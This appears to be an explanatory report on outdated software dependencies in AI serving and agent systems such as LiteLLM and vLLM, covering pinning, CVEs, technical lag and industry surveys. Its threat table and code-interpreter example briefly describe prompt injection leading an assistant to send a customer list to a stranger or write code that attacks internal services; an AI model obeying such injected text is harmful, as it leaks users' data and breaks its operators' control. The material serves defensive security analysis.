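# Outdated software dependencies and the security of AI serving and agent systems

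## What AI serving and agent software is made of, and how it can fail

A software dependency is code that a program needs in order to run but that someone else writes and maintains. It is outdated when the installed copy is older than the newest release. Outdated dependencies are a security risk because new releases often fix flaws, and attackers can use the announcement of a fix to find the flaw in older copies. The programs that run AI models have a large number of dependencies, most of them ordinary ones such as web frameworks, image decoders, and numerical libraries. An attacker who breaks into these programs may be able to steal the access keys companies use to buy model output, the text of users' conversations, and a model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them run it.

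*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observed that research on the security of language models has mostly looked at the models and much less at the packages around them. That leaves open how much real exposure comes from conventional software flaws rather than the model's own behaviour, and whether those flaws give thieves a path to the weights. Answering these questions first requires identifying the software involved and how its parts connect.

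### From a user's question to a tool call

In a hypothetical example, an employee asks a company's internal assistant for last month's sales by region. The assistant is an agent scaffold, a program around a model that lets the model call tools, run code and keep state. The scaffold holds the conversation so far, a list of available tools and a credential for the gateway, where the request goes next.

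A gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, is a service that routes requests to model providers and holds their access keys. In a reference deployment that Intel publishes, an entry point decrypts each request and forwards it to LiteLLM. LiteLLM looks up the caller's "virtual key" in a database and rejects the request if the key is invalid. According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway checks a cache for the key first and queries the database only if the cache has no entry. It then checks the budget, applies rate limits to the key, the user, the team and the whole server, chooses among several deployments of the same model, and rewrites the request in the format the chosen provider expects. If a user attaches a link to an image and the provider cannot fetch links, the gateway downloads the image, so it also handles files made by strangers.

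Credentials accumulate in the gateway. Applications receive only virtual keys, which stand in for the real provider keys and can carry their own spending limits. According to LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, a Postgres database stores the list of models, the keys and the spending records, and a "salt key" encrypts the provider keys that an administrator enters. A master key authorises every management operation and, by default, is also the password to the administration page. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, the logs can also hold message content, and they show which tools each request offered and which the model called. An intruder with full control of a gateway could therefore spend money at every provider the company uses and, where message content is logged, read what its employees have been asking.

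The gateway may send the request to a commercial provider, whose software outsiders cannot inspect, or to a model server that the company runs itself, as in Intel's deployment, which uses a self-hosted Llama model. A model server is software that loads a model's weights and answers requests. One of the best known is vLLM, which began at a University of California, Berkeley laboratory. The machine that runs the model server holds the weights on disk and in the memory of its graphics processors, and it handles every prompt unencrypted.

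The access key that an operator can set on vLLM guards only part of the server, according to vLLM's *Security*. Anyone who can reach the machine can use the other functions, including some that run the model and some that interfere with its operation. When a model spans several machines, the traffic between them is neither encrypted nor authenticated, and it is exposed unless the operator isolates the network. PyTorch, the numerical framework underneath, may also open a network service that accepts connections from more of the network than the operator intended. vLLM's maintainers recommend placing a filtering proxy in front of the server and blocking all other access to it.

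The model cannot query the sales database itself, so it replies with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The scaffold then makes the call with its own database password. The tool could also be a web search, a code interpreter or an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools or data to a model through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The result goes back into the model's input, and the whole path repeats until the model produces an answer for the employee.

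Some model servers can make tool calls themselves. vLLM does so only if the operator enables the feature. One of its demonstration tools runs model-written code in a container, a partly isolated software environment. By default, that container can reach the surrounding network. The vLLM project flags this as a particular concern because an outsider may influence the code through prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions.

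### Packages, versions and the tree under a model server

Almost all the software on this path contains code from more than one author. Developers distribute code as packages, each with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Python packages mostly come from PyPI, a public registry, and an installer such as pip downloads the listed packages.

vLLM (2026) lists 69 packages as requirements of version 0.21.0, published on 15 May 2026. These are its direct dependencies, the ones its developers chose. Each entry may carry a version constraint. Sixteen name one exact version, 31 give a minimum or a range, and 22 give only a name, which any version satisfies. The listed packages have requirements of their own, and those bring in transitive dependencies, which a machine installs because another package needs them. A small branch of the tree looks like this:

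```
vLLM 0.21.0
├── torch                    exactly 2.11.0
├── pillow                   any version
├── typing-extensions        4.10 or newer
└── fastapi                  0.115.0 or newer
    └── starlette            0.40.0 or newer, but below 1.0.0
        ├── anyio
        └── typing-extensions
```

vLLM's list includes FastAPI, a framework for building web services. It doesn't include Starlette, the toolkit FastAPI is built on, but Starlette is installed anyway because FastAPI requires it. The range of Starlette versions in the tree comes from the notes for a February 2026 FastAPI release (NewReleases, *pypi fastapi 0.128.3*); other FastAPI releases may accept a different range. The bottom row comes from the requirements of Starlette (2026). Typing-extensions appears twice, as a direct and as a transitive dependency, so the installer has to find a single version that works for both packages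 that require it.

Because of the range on Starlette, a machine with that February release of FastAPI cannot install Starlette 1.0.0, which came out on 22 March 2026. The newest version it can install is 0.52.1, from January. This limit comes from FastAPI, not from the operator of the model server.

Operators who want the same installation every time use pinning, which pip's *Repeatable Installs* defines as requiring one specific version of a package. Pinning a direct dependency does not fix the versions of the other packages in the dependency tree. FastAPI's maintainers advise users to pin FastAPI but not its dependency Starlette, because each FastAPI release selects a suitable version. Two installations made months apart with the same FastAPI pin can therefore have different versions of Starlette. A lock file prevents this by recording what Real Python calls "a fully resolved set of dependencies",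 which includes the version the installer chose for every transitive dependency.

Pip can also check each downloaded file's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, and refuse a file that does not match. PyPI does not let a package change without a new version number. Both measures stop someone from swapping a file after the developer has approved it, but they don't help if the file was already harmful when the developer recorded the hash.

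LiteLLM's *Production rollout* recommends pinning versions for gateways and staying on a supported version. Both matter, because a pin blocks fixes as well as unexpected changes. Liu and colleagues found that the configuration of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, pinned two packages to exact versions with known flaws.

### How flaws get names and priorities

When a flaw becomes public, the maintainers or a security database usually issue an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Most serious flaws also receive a CVE identifier, a unique public label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE programme. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, authorised organisations, which can be software vendors, open-source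 projects or research groups, assign the identifiers. A published record needs little more than the identifier, a description and one public reference.

A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, without considering whether a given company uses the affected feature or whether attackers have exploited the flaw. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy.

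The KEV catalogue counts a flaw as exploited if someone has used it to attack a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers set up to attract intruders. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or a researcher's working demonstration. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that attackers have tried a flaw, but weaker evidence that anyone suffered loss. A flaw's absence from the catalogue proves little, because the catalogue excludes flaws without a clear remedy and cannot reflect attacks that nobody noticed.

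In June 2026, CISA directed federal agencies to patch according to real-world risk instead of CVSS severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The agency then retired its weekly vulnerability bulletin, effective 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

Risk differs from severity partly because it depends on reachability, which is whether an attacker can trigger the flawed code in a particular deployment. Several of vLLM's riskier features stay off until an operator enables them, including tool servers, add-on modules that extend its web interface, and a second network interface that has no authentication. A severe flaw in that second interface would affect only the operators who had enabled it, but a tool that only compares version numbers would alert everyone running the affected version.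 Operators can also underestimate their exposure, for example by believing that a firewall hides the server when they don't know about a service that PyTorch has opened.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins when maintainers publish the first release that contains it. It may go unnoticed for years before a researcher, a maintainer or an attacker discovers it. In the simplest sequence, the flaw is then disclosed, the package's maintainers release a fix upstream, and the fix is installed downstream, on the machines that use the package.

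Maintainers often fix a flaw before it is disclosed, because they prefer to have a repair ready. Liu and colleagues collected 890 flaws in packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of them before disclosure and 28% afterwards, and 3.1% never received a fix. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure was 56.2 months, nearly five years. These figures may be an imperfect guide to AI serving, because three packages account for 71% of the flaws, and two of those are Django, a general web framework, and Ansible, a tool for administering servers. Still, if the pattern holds even roughly, most flaws already have a fix when they are disclosed, and what happens after that depends on the people who use the packages.

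The exposure window is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its removal from a deployment. Suppose a flaw enters a package in January 2022, the maintainers release a fix on 1 April 2026 and publish the advisory on 3 April, and a company installs the new version on 10 May. The code was faulty for more than four years, but the exposure window lasted 37 days. Staleness is how far an installed version trails the newest one, in time or in releases. It does not establish whether a copy is flawed, even if the copy is ten releases behind or only a week old.

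Transitive dependencies lengthen the last stage. A model server gets a fixed version of Starlette only if the installed FastAPI accepts that version and the operator rebuilds the installation. If FastAPI's allowed range excludes the fixed version, the operator must wait for a new FastAPI release or override the constraint and risk breaking something.

### Five sources of exposure

Software on the request path can let an attacker in or cause other harm in five ways, which need different remedies. The examples are invented.

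| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known unpatched flaw | A disclosed flaw with an available fix that the operator has not installed | A hospital's model server uses an image library whose maintainers repaired and announced a memory error four months ago. |
| Unfixed flaw | A flaw for which no fix exists at the time in question | Intruders enter a gateway through a login error two days before its developers release a repair. |
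| Malicious release | A version of a package into which an attacker has put harmful code | A thief takes over a maintainer's account and publishes an update to a logging package that copies passwords from each machine that installs it. |
| Insecure setup | Exposure that comes from configuration, such as a missing password or a default key | A university connects a fully updated model server to the public internet without a password. |
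| Model behaviour | Harm that starts with what the model outputs or does, including under prompt injection | An assistant reads an email with hidden instructions and sends a customer list to a stranger. |

Only the known unpatched flaw is an outdated dependency in the strict sense, because it is the only case in which installing the newest version would have closed the hole. An unfixed flaw has no better version to install, but it becomes a known unpatched flaw once a fix is released and the operator delays installing it. The usual advice to update quickly backfires with a malicious release, because a company that updates within the hour installs it, while one that waits a month may avoid it. The university's server would be just as open on any version. No package update would stop the assistant from obeying the email, though a different model or tighter limits on what the assistant may send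 might.

This distinction affects how to read almost any statistic in this field. A survey that counts model servers open to the internet without a password measures insecure setup. A scan of version numbers measures known flaws without checking whether they are reachable. CVE-based records cover flaws in products and miss an individual operator's mistakes, such as a university's failure to set a password. Adding such figures together as outdated dependencies would inflate the problem. Counting only known unpatched flaws would be equally misleading in a comparison between conventional software and model behaviour, because the first four rows of the table all belong on the software side.

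Some incidents fit more than one row of the table. With the vLLM code interpreter, for example, injected text could lead a model to write harmful code, the container's open network could let that code reach an internal service, and the code could then exploit an old flaw in that service. The harm starts with model behaviour, but isolating the container or updating the service would also prevent it. Such an incident belongs in three rows, and if a tally allows only one, the choice will depend on which step the person counting happened to investigate.

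## Why dependencies in AI software fall behind

Researchers call the staleness of dependencies technical lag and usually measure it in time or in releases. Time lag is often the time between the releases of the installed version and the newest one, while version lag is the number of newer releases. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) defines a project's lag as the sum of the lags of all its packages, including transitive dependencies. A model server with hundreds of packages can therefore have a large total even if each package is only slightly behind.

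Suppose a company audits a model server on 30 June 2026 and finds three outdated packages. The packages and dates are invented.

| Package | Release date of installed version | Release date of newest version | Time lag | Version lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web framework | 10 January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 150 days | 12 releases |
| Image library | 1 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days | 1 release |
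| Text parser | 15 March 2024 | 15 March 2025 | 365 days | 1 release |
| Total | | | 545 days | 14 releases |

The text parser is the most outdated package by time, and the web framework is the most outdated by number of releases. But if the image library's May release fixed a serious flaw and the other packages have no known flaws, the image library is the only dangerous package, even though it is the least outdated. Its fix has been available for 60 days, twice its time lag. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026), a review of 18 studies, lists this waiting time separately as opportunity lag.

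Dependencies in ordinary software also fall behind. In npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the typical lag is seven to nine months, according to Panter and Eisty. They attribute lag to strict version constraints, the effort of testing updates and developers' fear that an update will break something. AI serving software has all of these problems and also depends unusually closely on particular hardware and drivers.

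### Exact pins

vLLM's developers began pinning every package in their test environment because unannounced upgrades kept breaking the tests. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, described a test that passes on Monday and crashes on Wednesday, although no change to vLLM explains the failure. Hours later, the developers find that FlashInfer, a library of routines for graphics processors, has released a new version and that their build has picked it up. Other packages and their transitive dependencies caused the same trouble.

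The team now uses lock files, which it updates periodically. Each update requires running the full test suite of 266 jobs. Luu reports that breakages from dependencies are no longer a recurring problem. As with any pinned dependencies, though, the team doesn't get security fixes until someone updates the lock file.

vLLM uses these lock files for its own tests, and an operator who wants repeatable installations has to maintain a separate one. Few operators have a test suite like vLLM's, so they have more reason to put off updates. Some also wait on purpose, in case a new release turns out to be malicious.

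### PyTorch, CUDA and the driver

A model server does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors. On NVIDIA hardware, this involves a device driver and CUDA, the company's platform for running programs on its processors. According to vLLM's *GPU* installation notes, vLLM's compiled code is incompatible with versions of CUDA and PyTorch other than those it was built with. It can also fail with the same PyTorch version if that copy was compiled with different settings. The maintainers recommend installing vLLM in a fresh environment. Operators who need a different CUDA version or want to keep their existing PyTorch must compile vLLM themselves.

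Updating AI software can also require a new GPU driver. According to Alibaba Cloud, CUDA 12.8 requires NVIDIA driver 570 or later, and CUDA 13.0 requires 580 or later. Other programs on the same machine use that driver, so the person running the model server may not be free to change it. In a vLLM forum thread, *Install using --torch-backend=cu129 but try to import cu13*, a user's installation failed because a CUDA 13 library was missing. With the latest CUDA version, the user instead got an error that the driver was too old, and could not upgrade it at the time. vLLM's maintainers reduce this problem by publishing builds for several CUDA versions, so a new vLLM doesn't always require a new driver.

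Upgrading PyTorch is also a lot of work for vLLM's developers. Their policy is to test with the newest stable PyTorch, and vLLM's instructions for contributors describe the process as "non-trivial". They start with PyTorch's release candidates, because if they find a problem after the final release, they have to wait for the next release or write a workaround. When the developer huydhn (2025) moved vLLM to PyTorch 2.7.0, the new version had dropped support for CUDA 12.4. The upgrade also required new versions of three other packages, which the developers temporarily had to build from source. Support for Intel's graphics processors had to wait for a newer Intel extension. The next upgrade took 58 days from proposal to completion (huydhn, 2025, *Update PyTorch to 2.8.0*), although some of that time may have preceded PyTorch's final release.

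Other packages add more combinations. Astral, which makes Python tools, publishes a separate build of packages such as FlashAttention for each supported pairing of CUDA and PyTorch. A fix in such a package reaches an operator only when someone has built it for the operator's pairing. A version mismatch can also break a working installation. A post on the PyTorch blog described this on Linux machines with Arm processors, for which the default registry offered only builds of PyTorch without GPU support. If any package in vLLM's dependency tree required a different exact version of PyTorch, pip would replace the working copy with one that lacked GPU support.

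A 2025 flaw in vLLM shows how this coupling affects security. A malicious model file could run code on the machine that loaded it, so vLLM's maintainers turned on a restricted loading mode in PyTorch. That mode was itself unsafe before PyTorch 2.6.0, and vLLM installed version 2.5.1 by default, according to OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists vLLM 0.8.0 as the first fixed version. Operators of older versions therefore had to upgrade both vLLM and PyTorch to get the fix.

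Companies that package vLLM for their customers also have to update its dependencies. To ship vLLM 0.11.1, Red Hat had to move PyTorch from 2.8 to 2.9.0 and use version 4.56.0 or later of transformers, a library that defines model architectures.

Upgrading a dependency can introduce a security flaw. A changed default setting in PyTorch 2.8.0, for example, created one in vLLM, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*.

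### Frequent releases and breaking changes

vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, according to Luu, and they have aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025. Since version 0.12.0, each regular release has raised the middle of the three version numbers, according to vLLM's release guide. Under vLLM's *Deprecation Policy*, releases of this kind may remove features. In the policy's example, version 0.9.0 marks a feature for removal, 0.10.0 turns it off by default and 0.11.0 removes it. At the current pace, those steps would take about four weeks. An operator who updates once a quarter could miss both the warning and the grace period.

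New releases can also fail in ways that tests don't catch. In May 2026, the developers issued two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0, after one problem broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model on some multi-processor machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and another sharply slowed DeepSeek V4 on certain hardware. The team has since added nightly tests of speed and accuracy. Luu argues that frequent releases make problems easier to trace, because each release contains about 500 changes instead of several thousand. Operators who skip six releases lose that benefit because they take on all the changes at once.

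Software built on vLLM has to follow the same schedule. Upgrading vLLM in the sendnn-inference plugin involves changing the pinned version, regenerating the lock file and running compatibility tests, according to vLLM's documentation. Versions 0.10.1 and 0.20.0 also required code to handle changes in vLLM. The plugin for Huawei's Ascend processors typically has a final release every three months, according to vLLM Ascend's *Versioning Policy*. vLLM has about six releases in that time, so Ascend users who install only final releases are usually several versions behind.

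### Container images

Many operators install a model server as a container image, a file that packages a program with the software it needs. The operator keeps running the same versions of that software until someone builds a new image and the operator switches to it.

Container images often build on other images. NVIDIA's vLLM image inherits libraries from its CUDA image, and a company might add its own code on top. If the bottom image has a flaw, a fix reaches the company only after someone has rebuilt every image above it. Panter and Eisty cite a study of Docker Hub, a public registry of images, in which nearly 70% of popular child images inherited from an outdated parent. The median lag was 5.63 months. The study covered general software, so the figures for AI images may differ.

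Regularly rebuilding an image doesn't guarantee a current model server either. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.12* and *vLLM Release 26.01* describe images with different PyTorch builds but the same vLLM version, 0.11.1. In the forum thread *Please fix the official nvidia/vllm docker container*, a user called the image "quite outdated". A reply said that NVIDIA updated its images monthly but seemed to value stability over the latest features. Later updates came quickly, and the image contained vLLM 0.24.0 by July, according to *vLLM Release 26.07*.

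### Abandoned packages

Sometimes there is no newer version to install. TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, is no longer actively maintained, and no updates or security patches are planned, according to its project page. Its last release, 0.12.0, came out on 30 September 2024, according to Snyk's *torchserve vulnerabilities*.

TorchServe has been abandoned, but a company that runs its newest version, 0.12.0, has zero lag for that package by both measures. A staleness report would therefore rank TorchServe among the healthiest packages on the machine. Any flaw discovered from now on will probably go unfixed, and the only lasting remedy is to move to a different model server.

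### Versions chosen by coding models

A dependency can also be years old when a developer first installs it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested whether coding models contribute to this. They gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow, covering 267 Python libraries. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven with downloadable weights.

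Each model answered every question under two prompts. The "inline" prompt asked for a version number in a comment beside each imported library, and the "explicit" prompt asked for a separate requirements file, which pip can use to install packages. The researchers looked up each version in a February 2026 copy of the OSV database, tried to install the packages, and checked whether the code was compatible with them.

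Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of tasks had at least one library version with a known CVE under the inline prompt, and 21.80% to 44.30% did under the explicit prompt. The median version that each model named inline was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended.

Depending on the model, 72.27% to 91.37% of the CVEs in the versions it chose were public before its cutoff. Wang and colleagues attribute these choices to the documentation and code that models learn from, where older versions appear far more often. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version comments named release 2.31.0.

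Telling the models to avoid versions with known flaws made little difference, and the share of affected tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.50% to 54.80%. Giving them a list of safer versions worked much better, reducing the models' shares to between 10.90% and 27.60%.

The researchers sampled only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so these percentages don't apply to Python libraries in general. When a model gave no version, they substituted the newest release from February 2026 and counted any flaws in it. GPT-5.4 named versions for only 6.45% of library uses under the explicit prompt, yet 28.10% of its tasks counted as vulnerable, so substituted releases must account for many of them. Substitution probably also explains why Django 6.0.1 was the most common vulnerable version, since it is newer than almost all the models' training cutoffs.

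This problem has little effect on the inline result. Four models named a version for more than 90% of library uses, which left little room for substitution, and between 46.20% and 52.10% of their tasks had a known flaw. But many of the chosen versions could not be installed together or did not fit the code. Only 7.60% to 26.30% of inline tasks had a known flaw and passed the installation and compatibility checks. That range is a better guide to how often a developer would end up with working but vulnerable code.

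### When the fix is in another major version

Wang and colleagues also checked whether each vulnerable version had an easy fix, meaning a release without a known CVE in the same major series (releases with the same first version number). Only 63 of 1,289 distinct pairs of library and vulnerable version had one, leaving 95.11% without.

Moving to a new major version can take a lot of work because developers conventionally save changes that break existing code for these releases. It can mean rewriting code and upgrading other packages as well, whereas an upgrade within the same major version should need little more than a test run.

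OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in transformers that let a malicious model repository run code on a machine that loaded it, despite a setting meant to prevent this. The flaw was introduced in version 4.53.0 and fixed in 5.5.0, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241*. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.04* lists transformers 4.57.6 with vLLM 0.19.0, and its *vLLM Release 26.05* lists transformers 5.6.0 with vLLM 0.20.1. An operator who gets the fix by switching images therefore also gets a new major version of transformers and a new vLLM. Operators of vLLM 0.9 can't install the fixed version without upgrading vLLM, because that series requires transformers below 4.54.0, according to vLLM's *Previous Releases*. Operators who load only trusted models may never run the flawed code.

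The 95.11% figure is less alarming than it appears, partly because Wang and colleagues counted a release as clean only if it had no known CVE of any severity. An upgrade within the same series that fixed a critical flaw but left a minor one would make the operator safer, but it would not qualify. The figure also counts each pair once, however often the models chose it, so it does not measure how often a developer would face a major upgrade.

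When the researchers prepared their list of safer versions, they found a clean release, meaning one without known CVEs, for 91.33% of the libraries. Both results can be true if the clean releases are mostly in a different major series from the ones the models chose, or if many of the vulnerable pairs come from the few libraries with no clean release.

For some packages, the major-version test understates how disruptive an upgrade can be. Every vLLM release so far has 0 as its first number, so all belong to one major series. But vLLM's policy allows feature removals whenever the middle number changes, so an operator could lose a feature even when upgrading within that series to a release with no known vulnerabilities.

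## How many AI projects and services run versions with known flaws

Figures on lag do not show how much AI software contains known flaws. Academic researchers have checked the version constraints that AI projects publish, and security companies have counted flaws on their customers' machines. Both approaches find high rates of known flaws, but most of these flaws pose little danger to the systems that contain them.

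### Open-source model repositories

Liu and colleagues started with 72 language models from an earlier review of 395 papers, searched for each model's code on GitHub, and added seven popular models that the review had missed. This gave them 52 projects. The projects' code imports 482 packages, 94 of which belong to Python's standard library. They took their 890 flaws from Snyk's vulnerability database.

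Some of the repositories contain a configuration file that lists packages to install, often with version constraints. The researchers counted an exact constraint as vulnerable if the version it named had a known flaw, and a loose constraint, such as "this version or later", as vulnerable if any version in its range did. By this test, 25 of the 33 projects with configuration files (75.8%) had at least one vulnerable constraint. The test flagged 19.8% of exact constraints and 28.5% of loose ones. The transformers library had the worst result, with 18 of its 22 constraints flagged.

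Liu and colleagues give the number of projects with configuration files as 30 in their data description but 33 when reporting this result. If 30 is correct, the share is 83%.

The gap between exact and loose constraints does not show that pinning is safer. If a project accepts transformers 4.28 or later, the study counts that constraint as vulnerable because version 4.28.1 has known flaws. But pip would normally install the newest version that the project's other packages allow, which might have none. Among packages with any recorded flaw, a median of 87.5% of versions were affected, so a wide range almost always includes an affected version, and the 28.5% figure is a poor guide to what people install.

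The configuration files mostly list direct dependencies, so the test would miss most flaws in transitive ones, which also lowers the count.

A project's repository also doesn't show which versions people run. Many of these projects are research code, and their average year of creation was 2021. Someone who wants to serve StarCoder today would probably load its weights into a model server such as vLLM without installing the packages listed in StarCoder's own configuration file. Only nine of the 52 projects had merged a change that addressed a vulnerability, which suggests that few receive regular security maintenance.

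TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws. TensorFlow alone accounts for 200 of the 239 disclosed in 2021, the peak year. This concentration distorts any statement about the typical flaw, but it has less effect on the 25-of-33 result, which depends on the versions that projects list.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reachability. Many of the flaws would also be of little use to a thief. The largest group, 262 flaws, was denial of service, in which an attacker crashes or stalls a program. Only 29 were classed as arbitrary code execution, which can give an attacker control of a machine.

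### Cloud software in general

Figures for ordinary cloud software provide a baseline. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) covers tens of thousands of applications that the company monitors, all run by its own customers. Datadog sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about flaws.

In January 2026, the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. This lag of about nine months is at the upper end of the range that Panter and Eisty reported for npm. Java dependencies were the furthest behind, at 492 days. The median lag was 295 days for services deployed less than once a month and 172 days for those deployed daily.

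Datadog also found that 87% of organisations had at least one known exploitable flaw in a deployed service, and that 40% of all services had one. It identified these flaws from a catalogue kept by the US standards agency NIST, CISA's KEV catalogue, GitHub's advisories and ExploitDB, a public archive of exploit code. "Exploitable" therefore means roughly that someone has exploited the flaw somewhere or published code for doing so, not that an attack would work against the particular service.

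Newer libraries had fewer known flaws, averaging 1.3 for those published in 2025, 1.9 for 2024 and 3.8 for 2023. Six flaws in Spring, a family of Java web frameworks, explain much of the 2023 figure. Part of the remaining difference may arise because researchers have had less time to examine the newer code. Liu and colleagues found that the median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure was almost five years, which suggests that many flaws in the 2025 libraries are still undiscovered.

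According to Datadog's report, 50% of services had an exploitable flaw when the organisation used an end-of-life version of the programming language, compared with 37% when it did not. End-of-life versions no longer receive fixes from their maintainers. A press release from Datadog (2026) gives the lower figure as 31%.

The report's 37% fits better with Datadog's other numbers. About 10% of services ran on an end-of-life version. If half of those had an exploitable flaw, about 39% of the remaining services would need to have one for the overall figure to be 40%. This calculation is rough because the report groups services by whether the organisation uses any end-of-life version of the language, not by the version each service runs. Using an unsupported version is associated with more flaws in both publications, but the gap is probably nearer 13 percentage points than 19.

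### AI software in use

Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) comes closest to measuring known flaws in deployed AI software. Orca, which sells security products, collected data from the production systems of more than 1,200 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Among organisations with AI packages, 81.2% had at least one known flaw in those packages and 74.1% had a critical one. In Orca's 2024 report, 62% had a known flaw.

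Orca defines AI packages broadly. It most often flagged Pillow, an image library, which had known flaws at 92.1% of AI adopters, followed by the numerical library numpy at 70.6%. The figure for vLLM was 8.7%. A company could therefore count as running vulnerable AI software because its website uses an old copy of Pillow to resize photographs. The second most widespread individual flaw, found at 46.9% of AI adopters, was a 2021 numpy flaw with a medium CVSS score of 5.3.

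The 92.1% and 81.2% cannot be shares of the same group of organisations, because any organisation with a flawed copy of Pillow would count towards both. Orca probably used different denominators, which makes the individual percentages hard to interpret. The general finding that flawed copies are common is still credible.

It is less clear that AI software is worse than other software. Orca Security found in a separate 2026 report on application security that more than 81% of organisations deployed vulnerable dependencies of any kind, almost the same share as deployed vulnerable AI packages.

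Orca reports that 99.9% of AI flaws with an available fix remain unpatched. The figure comes from 104,390 alerts that customers "could close today", of which 104,284 were open. If alerts drop out of the count once a customer fixes the flaw, as that wording suggests, the share would be close to 100% however quickly customers patched. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how many fixes they install.

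Orca also reports that 50.1% of alerts concern a flaw with a public exploit, up from 0.2% in 2024. An increase this large in two years may partly reflect a change in what Orca counts. A public exploit is also weaker evidence than before that a flaw can be exploited. The security company VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws with 2025 identifiers, and found that much of the growing amount of AI-generated exploit code did not work or was fake.

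Tenable (2025), another security company, found a critical flaw in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software and in 50% of those without it. ITPro's *AI is putting your cloud workloads at risk* gives Tenable's figures as 72% and 59%, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 20.

The comparison does not show that AI packages cause the difference. According to ITPro, a key factor is that many AI workloads run on Unix-based systems with many other libraries. Tenable found one critical flaw in curl, a common data-transfer tool, in 30% of AI workloads. A fairer test would compare AI workloads with others that have the same operating system and a similar number of packages.

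In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 of the most heavily used images on Docker Hub. They found a known flaw in 96.3% of them and a critical one in 93.4%. Operating-system packages accounted for 76.9% of the severe findings. These results cover software in general, and the researchers did not report AI images separately.

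The number of flaws found also depends on the scanner. The researchers ran three vulnerability scanners, each with a different database, on every image. Only 2.7% of the distinct flaws were reported by all three scanners, while 66.8% were reported by just one. The best scanner found 66.9% of the total. A company could therefore appear to have many more or fewer flaws after changing scanners, even if its software stayed the same.

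There is still no good public measurement of how many running model servers, gateways and agent scaffolds have known flaws that an attacker could reach. A study would need to sample these programs specifically, record their installed versions and transitive dependencies, and check which features each operator had enabled. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that known flaws are probably as common in AI systems as in other cloud software, which has known flaws at most organisations.

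### Severity in context

Datadog also estimated that only 18% of critical flaws remained critical once it took their surroundings into account, the same share as a year earlier. The share was 2% for .NET dependencies and 49% for PHP dependencies.

Datadog starts with the CVSS score and changes some of its inputs. It lowers the impact rating if the service is not in production. If a flaw requires network access and the service is not exposed to the internet, Datadog treats the flaw as requiring local access. It rates the attack as more difficult if the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates a less than 1% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. It also lowers the score slightly if no exploit is public.

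A flaw that starts at 9.8 shows the effect most clearly. Such a flaw typically lets a remote attacker take full control of a system without a password or any action by a user. The scores below come from applying Datadog's rules to the CVSS formula. Each later row changes one condition from the first.

| Situation | Adjusted score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| In production, open to the internet, EPSS of at least 1%, public exploit | 9.3 | Critical |
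| No public exploit | 9.0 | Critical |
| Not open to the internet | 7.9 | High |
| EPSS below 1% | 7.7 | High |
| Not in production | 6.9 | Medium |

A 9.8 flaw stays critical only if the service is in production and reachable from the internet, and its EPSS probability of exploitation is at least 1%. The lack of a public exploit does not by itself lower the rating.

This approach could understate the danger to AI systems. Many companies keep their model servers on an internal network, where Datadog's rules would downgrade every flaw of this type. But an attacker may already be on that network, or may reach it through a tool that runs model-written code, as in the earlier vLLM code interpreter example. The score also doesn't account for the valuable weights a model server may hold.

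The rules account for whether outsiders can reach the service, but not for whether the service ever runs the flawed function. Checking this could reduce the count further, but it requires analysing the program's code or observing it while it runs. Code analysis can miss functions that a program loads only in certain circumstances, so a finding that a flaw is unreachable is less certain than a finding that an operator has turned a feature off.

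### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Attackers exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws, about 1.4% in the first half of 2026 by VulnCheck's estimate. VulnCheck calculated this rate by dividing the 495 flaws it added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities by the number of CVEs published in the same six months (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

Some of the 495 flaws became public before 2026, so the 1.4% is not the share of 2026 flaws that attackers have exploited. Only about 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication. More of the 2026 flaws will probably join it later, since evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after disclosure.

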